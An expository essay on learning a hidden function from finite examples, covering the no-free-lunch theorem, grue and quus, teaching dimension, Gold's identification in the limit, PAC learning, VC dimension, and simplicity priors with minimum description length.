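# Inferring a hidden function from input-output examples: what finite data can and cannot settle

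## The problem, and why examples alone cannot solve it

Inferring a function from examples means working out an unknown rule from a finite list of inputs and their outputs. A function assigns exactly one output to each input, such as a price to each house, a diagnosis to each scan, or a plural to each English noun. Someone who has sorted a few hundred e-mails into spam and not-spam, and wants a program to sort the rest the same way, faces this task. So does a child who knows "dogs" and "cats" and must produce the plural of a word she has never heard. Machine-learning researchers call the task supervised learning. Philosophers call its general form the problem of induction, which asks what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, and they usually trace it to David Hume in the eighteenth century. In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*,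 Wolpert (1990) described the problem as how best to generalize from a set of input-output examples to a full mapping from the input space to the output space.

The trouble is that many functions agree on the examples and part company elsewhere. In a small enough case one can list them all.

### Eight functions that fit

Let each input be a string of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and let the output be a single bit. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111. To specify a function is to choose 0 or 1 for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. One of the 256 produced the outputs, and this one is the *target function*. The learner, which may be a person or a program, sees a *sample*, a finite set of input-output pairs. Suppose the sample has five:

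000 → 0, 001 → 0, 010 → 0, 100 → 0, 011 → 1.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that the learner treats as possible, which for now is all 256. A function is *consistent* if it gives the right output on every input in the sample, and the consistent functions in the class form the *version space*. Each example halves the version space, so eight functions remain after five examples. They differ only on the three inputs that the learner has not seen.

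| The output is 1 exactly when | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* and *c* are 1 and *a* is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* and *c* are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* is 1 and *a* differs from *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* is 1 and so is *a* or *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* is 1 and *a* differs from *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* is 1 and so is *a* or *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly two bits are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| at least two bits are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

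On each unseen input, four of the eight functions give 0 and four give 1. The split is even because changing only a consistent function's output at an unseen input, such as 101, produces another consistent function. Each function that gives 0 there is therefore paired with one that gives 1. Every row of the table fits the five examples equally well, though most people will prefer one, perhaps the last or the second.

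More data does not determine the output for any input that remains unseen. There are 1,048,576 possible twenty-bit inputs. After seeing a million of them, a learner still has 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ consistent functions, and half of these output 0 and half output 1 on each unseen input. If the hypothesis class contains every function, the learner can be sure of an output only by observing it.

To do better, the learner must start with fewer functions. Suppose it assumes that the output depends only on how many of the three bits are 1. Sixteen functions fit this assumption, and the same five examples rule out all but two of them, "exactly two" and "at least two". Both give 1 on 101 and 110, so the learner can predict two outputs it has never observed. If it assumes instead that changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the output, it starts with twenty functions and the examples leave four, which all give 1 on 111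 but disagree on 101 and 110. Under both assumptions together, only "at least two" fits the examples.

The examples were the same each time, so the extra predictions came from the assumptions and are only as reliable as those assumptions. If the target is "*b* and *c* are both 1", the learner that only counts bits will be wrong on 101 and 110, and nothing in its sample will reveal the errors. Whatever makes a learner prefer one consistent function to another is its *inductive bias*. The most severe kind of bias is to leave functions out of the class, but a learner can also keep them all and only rank them.

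### The no-free-lunch theorem

The standard answer is that no learner, however clever, can do without a bias. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published this result in the 1990s, and it is now known as the no-free-lunch theorem, though Schaffer called it a "conservation law" for generalization. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a compact version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*.

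Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of possible outputs. A learner sees the outputs of a hidden function from *X* to *Y* on some of the inputs and must guess the rest. It may use any rule that takes the sample and an unseen input and returns a guess. Its *loss* is the fraction of unseen inputs on which it guesses wrong. If at least one input is unseen, the average loss over all functions from *X* to *Y*, weighted equally, is (|*Y*| − 1)/|*Y*|, where |*Y*| is the number of possible outputs. This average is the same for every rule and every choice of seen inputs. With two possible outputs it is 1/2, which is also the expected loss from guessing by coin flip.

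The proof is the counting argument from the table. For a fixed sample and one unseen input *x*, the consistent functions can be sorted into groups whose members agree everywhere except at *x*. Each group has |*Y*| members, one for each possible output at *x*. The learner has the same sample whichever member is the target, so it makes the same guess, which is right for one member and wrong for the other |*Y*| − 1. The fraction of wrong guesses at *x* is therefore (|*Y*| − 1)/|*Y*|. This fraction is the same at every unseen input and for every set of outputs the sample might have contained, so it is also the average over all unseen inputs and all functions.

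In the three-bit case, the whole distribution of errors, not just the average, is the same whichever row a learner settles on. A learner that settles on "at least two bits are 1" guesses 1 on all three unseen inputs. Of the eight possible targets, it makes no errors on one, one error on three, two errors on three and three errors on one, for a total of 12 wrong guesses out of 24. Any other row gives the same counts, with the targets distributed differently among them.

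Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, sets aside part of the sample, lets each method learn from the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, points out that the theorem covers both, since both are rules that lead from a sample to a guess. Anti-cross-validation therefore beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses on, when targets are weighted by the size of the win. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is hard to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and takes the near-universal preference for cross-validation as a sign that scientists share a bias that none of them has managed to write down.

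### What the theorem assumes

The result that all methods do equally well depends largely on weighting all 256 functions equally. This amounts to assuming that someone chose the target by tossing a fair coin for each of the eight inputs. The tosses are independent, so the first five outputs carry no information about the other three. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under the uniform assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite an early critique by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe "in which learning is impossible".

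Wolpert replied that the real distribution of problems may not be uniform, but it could depart from uniformity in a way that hurts a given method as easily as in a way that helps it, so whoever uses the method must argue that the departure helps. In a later paper, he adds that he never recommended believing in the uniform distribution and uses it as a tool for comparing methods. A departure from uniformity is not enough by itself to avoid the result, since some non-uniform weightings are symmetric enough to preserve it. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof falls instead on anyone who asserts that all methods are equivalent, who must defend the weighting that makes them so. It is also unclear what it would mean for the world's learning problems to be drawn at random.

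They seem to me to be right about the claim of equivalence.

A weaker statement still holds without any weighting. For every method that works from data alone, there is a target on which it does badly and some other method does well. If the target is the first row of the table, a learner that answers the five examples with "at least two bits are 1" gets all three unseen inputs wrong, while a learner that favors the first row gets them all right. This is enough to show that every learner needs a bias.

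The theorem also counts only errors on unseen inputs. If we count errors on all eight inputs, a learner that remembers its five examples has an average error of 3/16, while one that ignores them and always answers 0 has an average error of 1/2. Methods then differ, but only in how well they remember the examples. Most of learning theory counts all inputs, and a similar limit holds there. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version in which the sample covers at most half of the inputs. On average, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4.

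A third condition is that every wrong guess is penalized equally. Otherwise, one method can outperform another even though neither has learned anything. For example, if the outputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely and the penalty is the square of the distance between guess and truth, always guessing 1 gives an average penalty of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3.

Finally, the theorem concerns methods whose only input is the sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also take a hypothesis class supplied by the user, and that a method can fairly be judged by how well it does relative to that class. If the class consists of the sixteen functions that depend only on the number of 1s, a learner that picks one consistent with the sample will be right on 101 and 110 whichever of the sixteen is the target, a guarantee it loses if it picks an inconsistent one. Learning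 theorists can therefore prefer some methods to others without contradicting Wolpert. This leaves open where the class should come from. The most popular answer is to favour simple functions, but that is itself a bias that needs defending.

### Grue and quus

Philosophers had found the same problem without the counting argument. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman agreed with Hume that "what has happened imposes no logical restrictions on what will happen", and added a harder example. A thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The same evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the first emerald examined after *t*. The date in its definition does not make "grue" more contrived than "green",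 because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes people's bias but does not prove that emeralds examined after *t* will be green.

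Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein raises a similar problem about what a person means. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you are asked for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so 5 is the answer that fits what you meant. All your past sums fit both functions. The sceptic grants you perfect knowledge of your own mind and behaviour, and asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Kripke argues on the sceptic's behalf that several candidates fail, including your dispositions to answer and the greater simplicity of addition. The sceptic concludes that there was never such a fact, whereas in Goodman's puzzle there is a fact about emeralds that future observations can reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's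 *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the long dispute over whether Kripke was right.

### Three different questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: which function the target is, what it outputs on the next input, and whether some other system has that function.

Predicting the next output can be much easier than identifying the function. The learner that only counted bits could not tell "exactly two" from "at least two", yet it could predict the output at 101. On twenty-bit inputs, a learner might choose a function that differs from the target on only one of the 1,048,576 inputs. It could then go years without making a mistake, despite having chosen the wrong function, because it would be wrong only on that input.

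The same problem arises when we judge what another system has learned. Suppose a teacher knows that the target is "at least two bits are 1", and her pupil has given the right output on the five inputs of the sample. The pupil may be using any of the eight functions in the table. Knowing the target does not help the teacher choose between them, because the unknown function is now the pupil's. Finding "at least two" the natural reading of the examples does not help her either, because the pupil's function depends on the pupil's inductive bias, which may not resemble hers.

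## Three standards of success and the examples each requires

How many examples a learner needs depends on what counts as success. Under the strictest standard, the learner must find the target function and know that it has found it. E. Mark Gold's standard, from the 1960s, requires the learner to find the target eventually, but not to know when it has done so. Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard allows the learner's final function to be slightly wrong, but requires the learner to finish within a number of examples that can be calculated beforehand.

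### Exact identification

A learner can be certain of the target once its version space contains a single function. A *specifying set* for a target is a set of inputs whose outputs rule out every other function in the hypothesis class. Its size depends on both the target and the class, as the three-bit functions in the previous section show.

If the class contains all 256 functions, the only specifying set is the full set of eight inputs, because changing a function's output at one input always gives another function in the class. For the sixteen functions that depend only on the number of 1s, four inputs are enough, one for each possible count, such as 000, 001, 011 and 111. For the twenty functions whose output never falls when a 0 becomes a 1, the number of inputs needed depends on the target. If the target always gives 1, the single example 000 → 1 rules out the other nineteen. If the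 target gives 1 exactly when at least two bits are 1, the learner needs six inputs, all except 000 and 111, because changing the output at any one of the six gives another function in the class.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) define the *teaching dimension* of a class as the size of the smallest specifying set for its hardest function, the one that needs the most examples. For the three classes above it is 8, 4 and 6. The name refers to a teacher who knows the target and picks the examples, while the pupil may hold any consistent function in the class. Because the pupil has this freedom, the two can't agree on a code in which the teacher numbers the functions and conveys the target's number by her choice of the first input. Without a code, even the best teacher needs a specifying set, and so does a learner that picks its own inputs.

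A few well-chosen examples can be enough to identify a function. Take functions that give 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that if *r* of the *n* bits matter, the smallest specifying set has *r* + 1 inputs, or *n* if every bit matters. Suppose the inputs have ten bits and the target is "the third and seventh bits are both 1". Three of the 1,024 possible inputs are then enough. The example 0010001000 → 1 shows that no other bit is required, since all the others are 0. The example 0000001000 → 0 shows that the third bit is required, and 0010000000 → 0 shows that the seventh is.

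Identifying a function can also take a very large number of examples. Suppose a class contains the function on twenty-bit inputs that always gives 1, together with the 1,048,576 functions that give 0 on exactly one input and 1 on all the others. A function with an exception can be identified from one example, the exception itself. The constant function takes all 1,048,576 examples, because each one rules out only one other function. The teaching dimension of a class is at most the number of its functions minus one, and this class reaches that maximum. Goldman and Kearns show that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing a single function, in this case the constant function, brings the teaching dimension down to 1. Anyone who wants to be certain that a rule has no exceptions, and can't rule any out in advance, is trying to identify the constant function.

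Even with the whole class written out, finding a smallest specifying set can be hard. Each input rules out some of the target's rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest inputs that together rule out all of them. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds the smallest solution, and most experts doubt that one exists. Repeatedly choosing the input that rules out the most remaining rivals gives a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

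Polynomials are the textbook case of a class in which the number of examples needed is known in advance. Any *d* + 1 points with distinct inputs determine a polynomial of degree at most *d*. If two such polynomials agree at *d* + 1 inputs, their difference has degree at most *d* and is zero at all of those inputs. A polynomial of that degree has at most *d* zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials are the same. Examples at only *d* inputs, *x*₁ to *x*_d, are not enough, because adding any constant multiple of (*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)···(*x* − *x*_d) leaves the outputs at those inputs unchanged.

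The same trick shows that no finite number of points is enough when the degree has no limit. Suppose the sample is 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 4. Among polynomials of degree at most 2, only *x*² fits. If cubics are allowed, *x*² + *cx*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) also fits for every number *c*, and its output at 3 is 9 + 6*c*, which can be any number. A fourth point fixes *c*, but the same construction then works one degree higher.

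Some infinite classes avoid this problem. If the learner knows that the coefficients are all non-negative whole numbers, two inputs are enough to identify the polynomial, whatever its degree. Suppose the target is 3*x*² + 2. Its output at 1 is 5, the sum of the coefficients, so no coefficient is larger than 5. Its output at 6 is 110, which is 302 in base 6, and those digits are the coefficients.

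This kind of certainty still requires that the assumed class contain the hidden function. It also requires accurate data, because a single misrecorded output can rule out the hidden function and leave a different one as the only function in the class that fits the examples.

### Identification in the limit

A learner with no bound on the degree can still guess the polynomial of lowest degree that passes through the points so far. From 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 4 it guesses *x*². If the next example is 3 → 15, it changes its guess to *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x*. If the target has degree *d*, the guess is right from the (*d* + 1)th point onward. But the learner does not know *d*, so it can never be sure that the next point won't change its guess.

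Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, made this a standard. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples of a target function, in which every input eventually appears, and after each example it outputs a program as its guess. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, it always outputs the same program and that program computes the target. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class and every order of the examples. The learner is never told that it has succeeded. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, compares the learner to a scientist, who abandons a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it but never receives confirmation that one is true.

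A simple learner meets this standard for a wide range of classes. Suppose the functions in a class can be listed as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, so that one program computes the output of any function in the list on any input. After each example, the learner guesses the first function in the list that is consistent with the sample. Let the target first appear at position *k*. Each of the *k* − 1 earlier functions gives a wrong output on at least one input. Once the sample includes such an input for each of them, the learner has discarded them all and guesses *f*ₖ from then on. It changes its guess at most *k* − 1 times. The polynomials with rational coefficients, of any degree, form one such class.

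It does not cover every *total computable function*, meaning every function for which some program halts with the right output on every input, because no list of the required kind contains them all. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives a short proof. If *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … were such a list, the function whose output at each number *x* is *f*_x(*x*) + 1 would also be total and computable. It would then have some position *j* in the list, and its output at *j* would be both *f*_j(*j*) and *f*_j(*j*) + 1, which is impossible. One can list all programs instead, but some run forever on some inputs, and a learner testing such a program has no general way to know whether to keep waiting or move on.

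This rules out one method of learning, but other methods can identify some classes that no such list contains. One example, from Zeugmann and Zilles, is the class of self-describing functions. The output of each function at 0 is the number of a program that computes it, so a learner can identify the function from that single example. Gold therefore needed a stronger argument to show that no algorithm can identify all total computable functions. His argument takes an arbitrary learner and constructs a function that the learner fails to identify.

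Suppose some algorithm did identify all total computable functions. We give it the outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, starting with 0 → 0, and note its guess. The later outputs could be all 0s or all 1s. Both continuations give total computable functions, and the current guess can be right about at most one of them. Since the algorithm identifies both functions, it must change its guess somewhere along at least one continuation. To find such a change, we test extensions of the current data by one 0, one 1, two 0s, two 1s, and so on, until the guess changes. We then keep the outputs that caused the change and repeat the search from there. Each search ends, so repeating it forever determines an output for every input. The resulting function is total, and it is computable because this procedure computes it. Yet the algorithm changes its guess infinitely often on this function, which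 contradicts the supposition.

The function that a learner fails to identify here depends on the learner, and a different learner may identify it easily, as in the weak form of the no-free-lunch result. Gold's theorem reveals a limit on computation more than on information. Schubert (1974), in *Representative Samples of Programmable Functions*, proved that every computable function has a finite sample for which all the shortest consistent programs compute the function. Let the target's shortest program have length *L*. There are finitely many programs of length *L* or less, and each one that does not compute the target fails on some input, by giving a wrong output or none at all. The sample includes one such input for each of these failing programs, along with the target's output. A shortest program that fits this sample is no longer than *L* and is not one of the failing programs, so it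 computes the target. A learner cannot in general carry out this elimination, because it cannot always tell a program that will never halt from one that is slow.

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, remove this obstacle by giving the learner information about running time. Suppose the learner knows that some program computes the target within a number of steps polynomial in the input length. It can then list pairs of a program and a polynomial, and reject a pair as soon as the program fails to give the right output within the number of steps the polynomial allows. Every test ends, every wrong pair eventually fails one, and the learner settles on a pair that passes them all. They show that the same holds for any class of functions with a computable limit of this kind on running time. The functions that Gold's argument constructs fall outside such limits because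 computing one of them involves running the learner on longer and longer samples.

They then drop the limit on the class and give the learner, with each input and output, a rough upper bound on how many steps the target's own program took. The bound is correct up to a constant factor that the learner does not know. Their illustration is a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the replies with its internal clock. This is enough to identify every function that a Turing machine can compute, including functions undefined on some inputs, provided the examples come from inputs where the machine halts. Extending the result to any physical device requires assuming that a Turing machine can imitate the device without slowing down by more than a known amount.

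Knowing the machine's running time makes an impossible task possible, but the method is very far from practical. The learner works through machines in order of size, and the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of their internal states. Papazov and Flammarion show that the task remains impractical even if the learner also sees each symbol the machine reads and writes and each move it makes, but not its internal state. They prove that no such learner can succeed on every machine with data whose total length is at most a polynomial in the machine's size, even for functions that a machine can compute in time proportional to the length of the input.

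Gold's best-known result, from a 1967 paper on language learning, concerns learners that get less information. They must identify a set, such as the set of grammatical sentences, from its members alone, with no labelled non-members. No learner can identify every set in the class that contains all finite sets of whole numbers and also the set of all whole numbers. To identify the infinite set, a learner must reach a point, after seeing finitely many numbers, where it guesses that set and no further numbers would change its guess. Otherwise someone could keep choosing numbers that do change it, and the learner would never settle. But if the numbers seen up to that point are then repeated forever, they are a complete presentation of a finite set in the class, and the learner still guesses the infinite one. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages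 from Positive Data*, suggest that the failure on such simple classes may at first have put researchers off the subject.

This problem does not arise for functions, because each example also gives negative information. The example 3 → 15 rules out 14, 16, and every other output at 3. Shafer notes that one can treat a function as a set of input-output pairs and apply Gold's definitions unchanged. If two different functions are defined on the same inputs, neither set of pairs contains the other, so a learner that has guessed the wrong function will eventually see a pair that refutes it.

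Gold's standard sets no limit on how long success may take. A learner that answers "always 0" to its first million examples, whatever they are, and only then starts working through its list also identifies the class. An observer could not tell from those first million steps that it would succeed.

### Probably approximately correct learning

According to Shafer, identification in the limit was a popular model of learning until Valiant's appeared. Valiant's model is called *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct". The inputs in the sample are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, which the learner need not know, and the target function determines their outputs. A function's *error* is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new input drawn from the same distribution. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a function whose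 error is at most ε. The allowance ε is necessary because the sample may miss rare inputs, and δ is necessary because an unlucky sample may consist of a few inputs repeated many times.

For a finite class *H* with |*H*| functions, the number of examples that suffices follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Take one function in *H* whose error is greater than ε. The chance that it agrees with the target on a single draw is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees on all *m* draws is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| such bad functions, so the chance that any of them is consistent with the whole sample is at most |*H*|e^(−εm). To make this no greater than δ, take

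*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the learner may choose any consistent function in *H*, by any rule it likes.

Suppose that ε and δ are both 0.05. If twenty bits are enough to describe any function in the class, the class contains at most 2²⁰ functions. ln |*H*| is then at most 13.86, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, and the formula gives 338 examples. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so 338 examples suffice whether there are a thousand inputs or infinitely many. Each extra bit of description adds about fourteen examples. Reducing δ alone to one in a million raises the total only to 554, but reducing ε alone to 0.01 raises it to 1,686.

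If the class contains every function from ten bits to one, then |*H*| is 2¹⁰²⁴ and the formula requires 14,256 examples. A learner could learn the whole function by seeing each of the 1,024 inputs once, so the guarantee is of little use. The formula requires so many examples because draws repeat and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. If one input accounts for 90 percent of the draws and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, a learner needs about 7,100 draws before it can expect to have seen half of those others. The class gives no information about the unseen half, so the learner could be wrong on all of them, an error of 5 percent.

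The following table compares the two kinds of requirement for four classes of functions on ten-bit inputs.

| The class contains | Functions | Teaching dimension | PAC examples (ε = δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every function | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 | 14,256 |
| "1 when certain bits are all 1" | 1,024 | 10 | 199 |
| "1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1" | 1,024 | 10 | 199 |
| "always 1", and "1 except on one input" | 1,025 | 1,024 | 199 |

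The last three classes need the same number of random examples, but a teacher needs a hundred times as many chosen examples for the last class as for either of the other two. The random and chosen counts differ because the learner has to deliver different things. In the last class, a PAC learner can guess "always 1" until it sees a 0. If it has missed an exception, it is wrong on only that input. If the input is rare, the error is small, and if it is common, 199 draws will probably include it.

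If all twenty-bit inputs are equally likely, an error of 5 percent means wrong outputs on about 52,000 of them, and the guarantee does not identify them.

The derivation never uses the assumption that the target belongs to *H*. If someone fixes a class of 2²⁰ functions before seeing the data, and one of them fits 338 random examples, that function probably has an error below 5 percent whatever the target is. The assumption only ensures that the class contains a function that fits. This is why the guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all functions equally. If the outputs on 338 different inputs come from coin tosses, the chance that any of the 2²⁰ functions fits them all is at most 2⁻³¹⁸. For nearly all targets, then, the learner finds no function that fits, and the guarantee doesn't apply. When the learner does find one, the fit is evidence that the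 function's error is low, but only because the class was small and was chosen before seeing the data.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The formula is useless when |*H*| is infinite, as it is for functions of the form "1 when *x* is at least *t*", where *t* can be any real number. Yet these functions are easy to learn, because on a sample of *m* different numbers they can produce only *m* + 1 patterns of outputs, each a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. How easy a class is to learn depends on how many patterns it can produce on a sample, which the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or *VC dimension*, measures.

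A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class gives exactly those outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The threshold functions have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single number but no pair, since none of them gives 1 on the smaller number and 0 on the larger. Functions that give 1 only inside a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides have VC dimension 4. They can produce all sixteen assignments of 0s and 1s to four points arranged as a diamond, but they shatter no set of five. In any set of five points, a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point make up at most four of them. A rectangle that contains these points also contains the rest, so no function in the class gives 1 on these points and 0 on the rest.

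If the VC dimension is *d*, the number of patterns on *m* inputs grows no faster than the *d*th power of *m*. On 1,000 points, rectangles can produce at most about 42 billion patterns, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ones. The proof of the PAC guarantee then counts these patterns instead of the functions counted in the earlier proof. It compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the outputs on finitely many inputs matter. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to *d* and to 1/ε. Goldman and Kearns credit Blumer and colleagues with proving that the VC dimension governs how many examples PAC learning requires, apart from the dependence on ε and δ.

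To learn a rectangle, the learner can guess the smallest rectangle that contains every point it has seen with output 1. This guess lies inside the true rectangle, so the learner errs only in the margin between the two. Mark off a strip along the inside of each true side, wide enough that a draw lands in it with probability ε/4. If the sample includes a point from each of the four strips, the margin lies within them and the error is at most ε. After *m* random draws, the chance of having missed at least one strip is at most 4e^(−εm/4), which for ε = 0.05 is below 0.05 once *m* reaches 351. Goldman and Kearns show that on a grid of whole-number points, a teacher who chooses the examples can identify any rectangle with six: two opposite corners, and for each corner the two neighbouring points just outside. If the sides can lie at any real number, no finite sample identifies the rectangle exactly,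 because a side can always move a little without crossing a point in the sample.

A class with an infinite VC dimension has no PAC guarantee. For every *m*, it shatters some set of 2*m* inputs, which means it contains every possible function on that set. If each draw is equally likely to be any of those inputs, a sample of *m* covers at most half of them, so the no-free-lunch argument of the previous section applies and the average error is at least 1/4. We can't safely judge how many examples a class requires by counting its adjustable numbers, because the class "1 when the sine of *wx* is positive" has only one, *w*, and shatters sets of every size.

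### Noise and changed inputs

The derivation above assumes that the outputs in the sample are correct. Suppose instead that each one has a probability η of being flipped, independently of everything else. The target itself will then disagree with some of the examples, and perhaps no function in the class fits them all. The learner can still choose the function with the fewest disagreements. Consider a rival whose error is greater than ε. On the draws where it differs from the target, the target matches the recorded output with probability 1 − η and the rival with probability η, so the rival can equal the target's score only through an unlikely run of flips. Bounding the chance of such a run gives the earlier formula with a larger denominator:

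*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

For the class with twenty-bit descriptions, flipping 10 percent of the outputs raises the number of examples required from 338 to 843. Flipping 40 percent raises it to about 16,700. At 50 percent, the denominator is zero and no sample is large enough, because the recorded outputs are then random and carry no information about the hidden function.

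This version assumes that the target is in the class. If it is not, the learner can aim only to do nearly as well as the best function in the class, which may still be a poor one. It then needs a sample large enough that every function's rate of disagreement on the sample is within ε/2 of its true rate. A standard bound gives 2(ln |*H*| + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples, or 14,042 for the same class.

Random flips average out over many examples, but systematic mistakes do not. If the person who labels the e-mails always marks newsletters as spam, more examples will only bring the learner closer to the labeller's function, mistakes included. The PAC guarantee holds for whichever function produced the recorded outputs, and the learner cannot tell from its sample alone whether somebody meant a different one.

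A change in the distribution of inputs can undo the guarantee even when every output is correct. A function with an error of 5 percent under the old distribution may be wrong on every input from a new source, if that source draws only from the 5 percent. The increase in error is limited when the two distributions overlap enough. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old, the error can grow at most tenfold, from 5 percent to 50. A learner that knew this in advance could aim for an error of 0.5 percent on the old distribution, which takes 3,372 examples instead of 338, to keep the error on the new one at or below 5 percent.

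Exact identification avoids this weakness because a learner that has seen a specifying set, in a class that contains the target, has the right output for every input, whatever source the inputs come from. The PAC guarantee doesn't cover inputs that the old source never produced, so a PAC learner's outputs there depend entirely on its inductive bias.

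## Choosing among the functions that fit by simplicity

When several functions fit a sample, most people favour the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. To apply it mechanically, a learner needs a numerical measure of each function's simplicity and a rule for how much differences in that measure matter. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed such a measure for anything a computer program can produce.

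### Simplicity in bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two thousand-digit numbers. One is all 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, and any program that prints it has to contain its digits, so the program is about as long as the number. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is shorter, but it fits many numbers and so does not identify this one.

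Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

Lattimore and Hutter measure the complexity of a function on a finite set of inputs by the length of the shortest program that reads the list of inputs and writes the list of outputs. By this measure, "output the last bit" is simple even if the inputs follow no pattern. A typical function from twenty-bit inputs to one bit has a complexity of about 1,048,576 bits, one for each output.

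A *simplicity prior* uses these lengths to give a function of complexity *K* the weight 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, a condition that also lets the machine detect where a program ends. If coin flips determine the machine's input, the chance that the input begins with a given program of length *L* is 2^(−*L*), and it can't begin with two such programs at once. Every function that has a program gets some weight, so the learner rules none of them out in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a compromise between Ockham and the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits.

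### Rules with exceptions

Often a short rule fits most of the sample, while a longer one fits all of it. Under *minimum description length*, the learner chooses between them with a two-part code. It counts the bits needed to state each rule, adds the bits needed to state the outputs once that rule is known, and picks the rule with the smallest total.

Suppose each input has sixteen positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. A rule copies the value at one position and flips it if all the positions on a list hold a 1. If the list is empty, the rule never flips the value. Specifying each position takes 4 bits, and specifying the length of the list takes another 4. "Copy position 1" therefore takes 8 bits, while "Copy position 1, but flip it when positions 2, 5, 9 and 14 all hold a 1" takes 24.

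Suppose the 24-bit rule is the target. The 8-bit rule is then wrong on one input in sixteen, and a learner that uses it has to list the exceptions. With 32 examples and two exceptions, stating the number of exceptions takes log₂ 33 = 5.0 bits, since it could be anything from 0 to 32. Stating which of the 496 pairs they are takes log₂ 496 = 9.0 bits, so the total is 8 + 5.0 + 9.0 = 22.0 bits. The 24-bit rule takes 24 + 5.0 = 29.0 bits, since the learner still has to state that there are no exceptions.

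| Examples | Exceptions to the short rule | Bits with no rule | Bits with the short rule | Bits with the longer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 16.1 | 28.1 |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| 48 | 3 | 48 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| 64 | 4 | 64 | 33.3 | 30.0 |

With 16 examples, neither rule improves on writing out the outputs one by one. With 32 or 48, the learner adopts the short rule and treats its failures as accidents. By 64, listing those failures takes so many bits that the learner switches to the longer rule, and each new failure would add about five bits. The short rule plus its list of exceptions also fits the whole sample, so at every stage the learner is choosing between consistent functions. These functions give different outputs for unseen inputs in which positions 2, 5, 9 and 14 all hold a 1.

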